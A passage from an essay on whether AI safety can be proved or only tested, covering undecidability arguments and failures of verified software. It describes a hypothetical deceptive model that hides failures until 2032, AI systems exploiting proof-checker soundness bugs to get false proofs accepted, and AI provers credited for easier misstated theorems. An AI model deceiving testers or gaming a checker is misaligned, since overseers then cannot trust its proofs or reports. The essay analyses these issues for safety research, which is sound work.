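Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates to fit known answers before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those answers in real use. They also found that the older method of recombining internal states tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest outputs. Their method, which approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates mattered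 about equally. When missing a danger was much worse than raising a false alarm, the older recombination method could be the better choice because it erred on the high side. A safety engineer might well accept that bias, but it is a tendency seen in small models and doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give the strongest mathematical result so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method describes the range of values at the first layer by their averages, their spread and some finer statistics, then calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any inputs through the network. For simple networks with random weights, they proved that this takes less computing than testing random inputs to the same accuracy, provided the network is wide enough and the required error small enough.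 In one experiment, the method used as much computing as running 5,695 random inputs, and it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695 with a typical error of less than 30%.

But these networks were untrained, and the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. Training creates the kind of structure that a presumption of randomness ignores. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the plan is to watch a model during training, record structure as it forms, and use the record to correct the estimates. Developers would then train the model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was acceptably small. The author admits that the Center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into better estimates, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The plan also needs a mathematical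 definition of good behaviour, so it doesn't avoid the difficulty of writing S.

### How long a test has to run

Defenders of proof reply to the advocates of testing that tests can't establish the very low failure rates that dangerous machines need. Suppose a machine fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt).

This falls to 5% when λt is about 3. To claim with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about 3 million hours without a failure. That would take one machine 342 years, or a thousand machines about four months. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and changing the program restarts the count. By the same reasoning, 200 successful trials of the tank's cut-off support a claim that it fails less than 1.5% of the time, but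 not that it fails less than once in a million trials.

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of calculation to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight has to be one in a billion, a tester with one copy of the system would expect to wait over a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar point the same year. If a tester starts with no view about the failure rate and the system runs for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about one half. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and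 the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even the international safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli considered two ways to shorten the wait. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers remove bugs. An experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

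The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. As with the tank's two switches, the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested this assumption by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli calculated that if joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. The Alignment Research Center makes the same assumption when it multiplies three one-in-a-million chances, so an explanation that overlooks a connection between the conditions could greatly understate the risk.

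This argument doesn't show that proofs reach the required level either. Butler and Finelli say that no experiment can determine whether formal verification or voting is more effective at such low failure rates, so engineers have to choose by extrapolation or reasoning. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler prefer formal mathematical methods for life-critical systems, provided that engineers keep the designs simple enough to verify. Their preference is reasonable because a proof can rule out a whole class of faults without waiting for them to occur, although it doesn't provide a measured failure rate.

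The number of trials is a smaller obstacle for AI than for aircraft, because developers can run many copies of a chatbot at once. Running 3 billion test conversations would be expensive but possible. However, a person or a program has to judge every answer, and the resulting figure applies only if the test conversations resemble the real ones. An attacker can search for a prompt that ordinary users would never type. The model may also behave differently outside the test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of tests before then would reveal the failure unless the testers convinced the model that 2032 had arrived.

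### What each camp would accept

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing can't provide rigorous, quantified guarantees because nobody can test every input and every future environment. This slightly overstates the problem, since three million hours without a failure do support an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit depends on stated assumptions, as the conclusion of a proof does. But it is often too high to be reassuring, and a hostile user or a deceptive model can make the assumptions false.

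The two camps mostly agree about what people should work on. Ammann wants a "portfolio" in which developers use the best safety methods available at each stage, and Hatfield-Dodds uses the same word and calls verification an important part of it. Both want more tests and more verified software, but they disagree about how much of the effort should go into formal models of the world.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark rejects proof in "the weak sense of persuading some judge" and asks for harm to be impossible under the laws of physics. A safety case is an attempt to persuade a judge, so it would not satisfy him however much evidence it contained. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a small risk, but they still want developers to calculate it from an explicit model before a dangerous system operates.

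The difference matters most when a powerful AI is ready but nobody can prove it safe. Omohundro's rule would keep it out of dangerous settings. Hatfield-Dodds also wants high assurance before anyone develops or deploys an AI that could cause a catastrophe, but would accept evidence other than proof. That seems workable where people can notice and repair a failure, since they can use it to improve the next test. Where the first failure could be irreversible, the arithmetic of testing favours Omohundro's caution, though the proof he asks for may be impossible to find.

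## Whether undecidability rules out proofs even inside the model

Several computer scientists argue that designers could not prove an AI safe even with a perfect model of the world. They rely on theorems, the oldest from 1936, on the limits of what any program can determine about other programs. Nobody disputes the theorems, but people disagree about what they imply for an AI.

### Rice's theorem

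Some programs finish, or *halt*, and others run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose a program D could. Somebody could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If D predicts that it halts, G runs for ever; otherwise, G halts. When G receives its own text, D's prediction about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure always finishes with the right answer.

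Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't. Whether a program ever prints the letter X is therefore undecidable, while whether it has fewer than 100 lines is easy to check because that is a fact about its text.

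The proof shows that a procedure for deciding the property would also solve the halting problem. Let q be a program that has the property, and suppose that a program that runs for ever without doing anything lacks it. (If the idle program has the property, use the opposite property instead.) To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a new program N that

1. runs M on w and ignores the result, then
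2. does whatever q would do.

If M halts, N behaves like q and has the property. If M runs forever, N never reaches the second step, so it lacks the property. Anyone who could decide whether N has the property could therefore decide whether M halts.

To apply this to safety, let the second step be an unsafe action. N then acts unsafely exactly when M halts, so no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever acts unsafely. A better definition of "unsafe" or a more complete model of the world would not change this.

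### Unverifiable AI and uncontainable superintelligence

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues mainly from a regress. Whoever checks a proof can make a mistake, so somebody has to check the checker, and so on. Each check can raise confidence, but never to 100%, and he concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". The paper lists Rice's theorem among further obstacles but proves no theorem of its own. It also proposes, without proof, that more capable systems are less likely to be controllable or verifiable.

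The regress applies to every proof, including that of Pythagoras's theorem, yet people still rely on geometry. When the checker is a few hundred lines long and many people have read it, the remaining doubt is a small part of the residual risk. Yampolskiy accepts that probabilistic checking can give as much assurance as people will commit resources to, and says the paper's own argument is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is".

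Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, suppose that people have a perfectly reliable definition of harm. They then use the construction above to prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. To apply this to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, they also assume that the machine can run any program on any input and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that no procedure can contain it, where containing it means stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise.

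The assumption matters because the halting problem applies to a machine that can run every program, since its input can be any program. But the proof also requires the machine to have access to the harmful operation. It assumes that running an arbitrary program in isolation harms nobody, and that harm comes only from the line of code that follows. So an AI could run any program and still be provably harmless if it had no such line or could reach it only through a verified gate.

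The best-known reply, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Designers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

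Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that an AI meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions. That may be true, but it is a claim about which programs are useful, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Two programs for the tank

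Two controllers for the water tank show what the theorem leaves open:

- Program A reads the temperature once a minute and turns the heater on only at 47 degrees or below.
- Program B follows the same rule, but each minute it also tests the next even number, starting from 4, to see whether it is the sum of two prime numbers. If it ever finds one that isn't, it switches the heater on for good.

Anyone can prove Program A safe at a glance, using the invariant from the first section. Program B is safe if and only if every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a similar program that opens a safe if it finds a counterexample, and calls the conjecture an open problem. That program passed every test of up to a million steps, by which time it had checked every even number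 up to 2,000,004.

Rice's theorem doesn't imply that Program B can't be proved safe. If somebody proves Goldbach's conjecture, a proof that B is safe follows in a few lines. But the conjecture might be true and have no proof from the axioms that the owner's proof checker uses, since Gödel showed that every consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. B would then be safe but never get its certificate.

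The owner doesn't have to settle the matter. The simplest solution is to refuse B and install A. If B has some other advantage, the owner can put a gate between it and the heater that passes on the command "on" only at 47 degrees or below, and the proof for that arrangement doesn't involve primes. A time limit would also work, because mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and at one even number a minute Program B would need nearly 4 trillion years to get that far.

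The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes, never approves an unsafe program and never refuses a safe one. A checker that may refuse some safe programs can easily always finish and never approve an unsafe one. Proof-carrying code works this way, and so does eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel. The eBPF verifier rejects every program it cannot prove safe.

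The gate is also an answer to a related argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. It may, but proving that behaviour stays within a limit doesn't require predicting the behaviour, just as the proof about the tank didn't require predicting when the controller would heat the water.

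### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system. The paper's main new theorem is about what happens when the system changes. A rewriting rule turns each program into a successor, and the theorem assumes that

- programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically,
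- a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor, and
- at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Then no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program and its rewritten successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

The assumption that a program that does nothing is unsafe is odd but easy to drop, because Rice's theorem requires only that rewriting changes the verdict on some programs and not on others. The assumption about identical behaviour is a more serious limitation. Two programs can behave alike today but contain different instructions for rewriting themselves, so the theorem does not cover much of what people mean by self-modification.

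Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether the successor of a program already known to be safe will also be safe. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rewriting rule produces successors that answer at most one input. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable part is whether the original program was safe.

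If an AI may rewrite everything except a verified gate, its behaviour can keep changing while the proof about the gate still holds. This contradicts the paper's further conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting the rewriting rule can take a system outside the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. It would lose much more if it had to stop changing altogether.

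Another theorem in the paper shows that, for any checker that observes a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, one can construct a sequence of systems that behave perfectly on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good reason to be cautious about testing, but it doesn't affect a checker that analyses the program itself, as in the proof for Program A.

### Finite rulebooks

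Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who decides whether to run programs written by an AI. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and a computer must be able to check the evidence for every verdict in finite time. Three requirements come out differently:

| Requirement | Can evidence identify every violator? | Can evidence identify every compliant program? |
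|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

You can confirm that a program takes a forbidden action by running it until it does, but no number of steps without that action proves that it never will. The "no" entries mean that no procedure can correctly decide every program in the category. It is still easy to prove that many individual programs never take the action, such as any program whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation.

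Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to approve it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rulebook approved the program, the program would find that evidence and perform the forbidden action. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program therefore cannot approve this one, so the search never ends and the program never does anything forbidden. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure, by less than 1,000 characters in Pérez-Acle's demonstrations.

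That argument proves to anyone who already trusts the rulebook that the program is safe. The gatekeeper can add the program to the list, but the enlarged rulebook will miss another safe program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence of ever stronger formal systems had the same structure, for reasons connected with Löb's theorem. A hostile AI gains little from such programs, because the gatekeeper will refuse them.

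### Complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) treats each interaction with an AI as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy the output must obey. Hasan proves that, for any sound formal system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n".

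Suppose the system did prove that some x has complexity above n. A program could search the system's proofs until it found a statement of this kind, then print the x it mentions. The program consists of a fixed part plus the digits of n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. But then that x has complexity below n, and the system has proved something false.

This is a correct version of a result Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and it also holds without the policy. The unprovable part is the claim about complexity. Hasan nevertheless infers that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above a given complexity, which is false for many policies. If the policy is that the last temperature in a log must be at most 49 degrees, a checker need only read the last line, however random the rest is. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output, but if the inference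 were correct, some compliant outputs would have no proof that a fixed checker could accept.

### Building only systems that halt

If undecidability comes from programs that may run for ever, designers could build only programs that are certain to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that people already have a judge, a program that determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations on each input and then stops. If the input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a computer could in principle run the network on each one and use the judge to check every output.

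This guarantee doesn't hold for an agent, because it runs the network repeatedly with no fixed end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, which they compare to mortality. They stress that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make its safety decidable. For any program M, we can write another program that takes a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and produces a harmful output if M has halted by then. This second program always halts, but it is harmful on some input exactly when M halts, so a general method for deciding whether such programs are safe would also solve the halting problem. The inputs must therefore be limited too, as they are in the neural network example.

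With both limits in place, the question becomes decidable, but the computation may be impossible in practice. A prompt of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 10^2,400 possible versions. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of cases to about 2⁸⁰, but even that many would take 38 million years at a billion checks a second. Pérez-Acle proves that no checking method can avoid long computations in every case. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of the result. If the checker answers before the program's time limit, its answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes take about as long as the time limit, which can mean about 2ᵐ steps for a machine with m bits of memory.

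Gumbau Mezquita objects that a certificate for one finite machine doesn't carry over to whatever the machine turns itself into. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every specification, whether it holds on all finite machines. That limit would matter for an AI that could move to any hardware or adopt any design, but a company that wants to certify the system it is about to switch on doesn't need such a procedure.

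Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to have a judge check each output as the network produces it, which avoids having to check every input. A harmless substitute replaces any output the judge rejects. The gate in the heater example works the same way. This method works for any network that halts, but it needs a judge that can detect harm, and nobody has written one for a chatbot.

### The price of refusing

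A checker that accepts only programs proved safe will reject some safe ones, and the theorems don't establish how many. Pérez-Acle measured this for all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence could determine whether a program would take a forbidden action in 98.2% of cases. In a separate sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and all of those showed unsafe behavior within 128 steps. Programs that a checker can't decide seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose.

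Cruder rules reject more safe machines. Pérez-Acle also tried refusing every machine whose description contained the forbidden action, even if the machine could never reach it. This rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. These toy figures can't be used to estimate what share of useful AI-written software would fail to get a proof, but they do suggest that the share of safe programs rejected rises with program size unless the checker improves too.

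Refusal also has to be safe. The tank's controller can always leave the heater off, and a computer can decline to install a program, but an AI that is already flying an aircraft needs a verified backup controller. Melo and colleagues' substitute output must be safe too, and they assume that every input has at least one acceptable answer.

Undecidability does not rule out proofs about trained neural networks, because a single run of a network halts and its possible inputs are finite in number. In practice, there are far too many inputs to check, and the shortcuts tend to give bounds too loose to be useful. CSER notes that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and developers don't usually make that effort. But they don't train networks to have short proofs either. Whether a large network has a usable proof of any important property therefore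 depends on the network and the property, and the undecidability theorems don't settle it.

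## How verified systems have failed in practice

Both sides of the dispute cite the record of verified software in use. Sceptics point to "proved" systems that attackers broke, while defenders reply that the proofs were correct and the fault lay elsewhere. Judging between them requires working out whether the fault in each case was in the proof, the specification, the model of the machine or the model of its surroundings. Unverified code that runs alongside the verified program counts here as part of the machine, because the proof assumes that this code works.

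### A compiler and a helicopter

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can make a correct program misbehave. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in the language C. If the same program gives different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is faulty. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

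Csmith's developers used their bug-finding tool to test CompCert, a compiler whose own developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's behaviour. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their results. They had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find a mistranslation. They found none of the middle-stage bugs that they had found in every other compiler.

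The mistranslations in earlier versions of CompCert came from its unverified front end. Another fault lay in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on the size of a number that has only 16 bits of space in the real instruction. As a result, CompCert sometimes produced instructions that no PowerPC chip could run, and the next program in the chain rejected them. The test results are unusually good evidence for verification, because the same tool tested verified and unverified compilers and found a clear difference.

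The seL4 kernel's proofs imply that a program in one compartment of a computer cannot interfere with another compartment without permission. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a project that put seL4 on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Hackers could easily have taken over the helicopter before the engineers replaced its software. In 2015, a team of professional hackers had six weeks to attack the new system, starting with access to a compartment that handled non-essential work such as running the camera. They could not get from there to the flight controls.

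Six weeks is a short time to test for rare failures, but the hackers had better access than a real attacker would expect. The result supports the theorem about compartments. It provides little evidence about the safety of the rest of the helicopter, which could still crash for reasons unrelated to hacking.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

In a distributed system, several computers have to agree on shared data even when messages arrive late or never. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Some of the bugs crashed servers or made them return wrong results.

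That total circulated on a mailing list for safety engineers. Faria (2017) thought it might mislead people and quoted more of the paper there, in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. All the bugs were where verified parts met other components: in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

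MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, observes that a specification may guarantee too little, for example by leaving out whether the server must carry out each request at most once. Suppose a customer's computer sends "withdraw £100", the reply is lost, and the computer sends the request again. If the specification doesn't require "at most once", a verified server can withdraw £200. Faults in the auxiliary tools can also be serious, because a script that misreads the proof checker's output can report a proof that doesn't exist.

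### "Provably secure" cryptography

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting messages in his new encryption system is as hard as factoring a large product of two secret primes. Nobody had proved that factoring is hard, so the guarantee was conditional. But the first attack would work even if factoring is hard. As MIRI recounts, Ron Rivest pointed out that the system is vulnerable if an attacker can trick its user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

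In a toy version with n = 77, the sender encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 77. To decrypt, the user looks for a number whose square leaves that remainder.

1. The attacker picks 10 and squares it. Since 100 = 77 + 23, the encrypted message is 23.
2. The attacker gets the user to decrypt 23. The squares of 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave 23, and the user cannot tell which of them the attacker chose. Suppose the user answers 45.
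3. Then 77 divides 45² − 10², which equals 55 × 35. The largest common factor of 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes.

An answer of 32 would have revealed the other prime, while 10 or 67 would have revealed nothing, so the attacker succeeds about half the time and can try again. Rabin's proof uses this argument to show that anyone who can decrypt can factor, and the user can decrypt. The theorem was correct, but the model of the surroundings did not include an attacker who could ask the user questions.

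MIRI's article also describes Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on an early form of RSA encryption, in which the attacker learned from the error messages that followed failed attempts. That form of RSA had no security proof, but a proof that left error messages out of its model would not have prevented the attack.

The security proof for a digital signature scheme called OMS was itself wrong. Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published the scheme in 2007 with a four-page proof. Two years later, other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain a mistake that nobody had noticed. The proof was written for human readers, not for a proof checker, which is meant to catch such mistakes.

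Wi-Fi failed even though its proof was sound. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read some of the traffic anyway. If an attacker blocks the phone's final message, the access point resends the previous one, and the phone installs the same key again. That resets a counter which is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. The phone may then combine two packets, m₁ and m₂, with the same secret bits k. Writing ⊕ for adding bits without carrying, the attacker can cancel k:

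(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can now read the other. The theorem is still true because the key never leaked. But users wanted private traffic, and the specification covered only the key and the identities. The formal model also left out the step where the phone installs the key, which is where the problem began.

### Memory that changes by itself

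Proofs about software normally assume that a computer's memory changes only when a program writes to it. Rowhammer, the attack Yudkowsky and Soares chose as their example, breaks this assumption. Memory cells sit so close together that reading one row many thousands of times can flip bits in the row beside it. Researchers described the effect in 2014, and a year later a team at Google used it to take control of a Linux computer by running an ordinary program. A proof that no program can write to another's memory doesn't rule out this attack, because the attacker changes that memory without writing to it.

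Side channels leak secrets through a machine's physical behaviour, such as its power use or the radiation it gives off. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in January 2018, relied on timing. To run faster, processors execute some instructions before they know whether they will need them. Work they turn out not to need is discarded but leaves traces, which a program can detect by timing its own memory reads. seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover timing, as its developers acknowledge.

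Both kinds of attack exploit errors in the model of the machine, and they affected verified and unverified systems alike. Engineers can add an effect to the model or change the hardware only after somebody has discovered the effect. Barwise's view that computers fit their models unusually well seems less true when somebody is looking for places where they don't fit.

### Thirteen flaws in a verified library

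The most detailed case from 2026 concerns libcrux and hpke-rs, encryption libraries from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, describes 13 vulnerabilities in these libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One of those nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal because versions of the code for different processors ordered bytes differently.

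The other four were in the formal specifications and proofs. Three concerned ML-KEM, a method for exchanging keys meant to resist quantum computers. Its specification contained a wrong constant and left out a step of the calculation, and one of its proofs was false. The fourth was an axiom that wrongly described how certain processor instructions multiply numbers, so the proofs that relied on it did not establish that the code was correct.

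A working checker should reject a false proof, but Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, reported that the build system didn't check proofs by default. So the weakness was in how people ran the checker.

Cryspen disputed the criticism, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes the company as writing that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". That could be true of the code people run and still give little assurance. If the running code uses the right constant and the specification uses a wrong one that affects the result, nobody has proved that the code meets the specification.

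Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) also points to an older library, HACL*, in which 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. It has had several bugs in nine years of use. That sounds like a good record for so much code, but it's hard to know how good without a bug count for a similar unverified library, like the one Csmith's makers had for compilers. Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified library and found the same types of fault. The two projects differed widely in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they re-ran the proofs automatically.

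### AI against the proof checker

In April 2026 a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, a compression program that ten other AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Its main theorem states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The programmer first removed every proof and all the documentation so that the Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports the result of about 105 million test runs over 19 hours.

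The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found that a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads archives. It also found a flaw in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every Lean program depends on. When given a large enough number, the runtime reserved about 23 bytes for data that could be far longer.

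A mistake in Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, could do more damage. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers that was then unsolved, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers produced a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug also got past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might cheat.

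The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to the developers' account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's kernel failed to check part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its authors had copied that part of the kernel's design.

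Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used a bug in Lean 4's kernel to prove that 0 = 1, with Lean's strictest checks switched on and no suspicious axioms in the report. Brossard warned that any safety certificate resting on proofs from the affected versions would need rechecking. Lean had other such flaws that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, two of which affected comparator. Its *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that Patrick Hulin had found one of the others with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

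The seL4 developers' advice to worry about hardware before logic still seems right for an honest engineer, who is unlikely to stumble on a proof that 0 = 1. But an AI rewarded for any accepted proof might well find one. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Using two checkers helps, but one can't multiply their failure rates as if the failures were independent, because whoever writes the proof can target bugs in both at once.

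This episode supports Tegmark and Omohundro's preference for tiny proof checkers. Lean's kernel had gained features for speed and convenience, and the Collatz bug was in the code that handled one of them.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, outside its kernel. When a program requests one character at an extremely distant position in a text, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results give a contradiction, which can be used to "prove" anything. Lean's report on the proof listed an extra axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem.

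Mathematicians now depend heavily on these checkers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Lean's developers checked it within a day and said they were fully confident in it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean's kernel has been written in several programming languages, which allows cross-checking.

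### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean a statement listed as the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 124. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Erdős had published the problem three times and had twice left out a condition. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result, and Aristotle had proved this easier version. The proof was valid, but the formal statement contained an omission that Erdős had made decades earlier.

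Such mismatches are common enough to distort the count of AI successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom review an AI agent's attempts at 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. The answer to one of the others depended on what Erdős meant by "density". *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some formal statements in a widely used benchmark dropped part of the original question or added a helpful assumption. An AI that proved one of these easier statements got full credit.

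Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this by accepting a proof only if its theorem is identical to a statement fixed in advance. Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI had translated. This prevents an AI from swapping in an easier theorem, though the AI can still benefit from a mistake the reviewer missed. Having AI review the statements is less reliable. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own checks. The agent kept failing to prove them and suggested ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

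The plain-language explanation that comes with a formal proof can also be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot silently corrected it and returned a valid proof.

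OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up has a written version and a computer-checked version in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between them. For example, to bound a certain function, one lemma in the written paper uses four more derivatives than it bounds, while the closest Lean version uses five, which is a weaker result. They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the computer hasn't checked it. If an AI offered a proof of its own safety with a readable summary, people would have to check the formal statement itself, because the summary could describe something else.

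### The pattern and its limits

| Case | What the proof covered | What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiled code behaves like the source program | No mistranslations found in the 2011 version; earlier faults in unverified parts | Machine |
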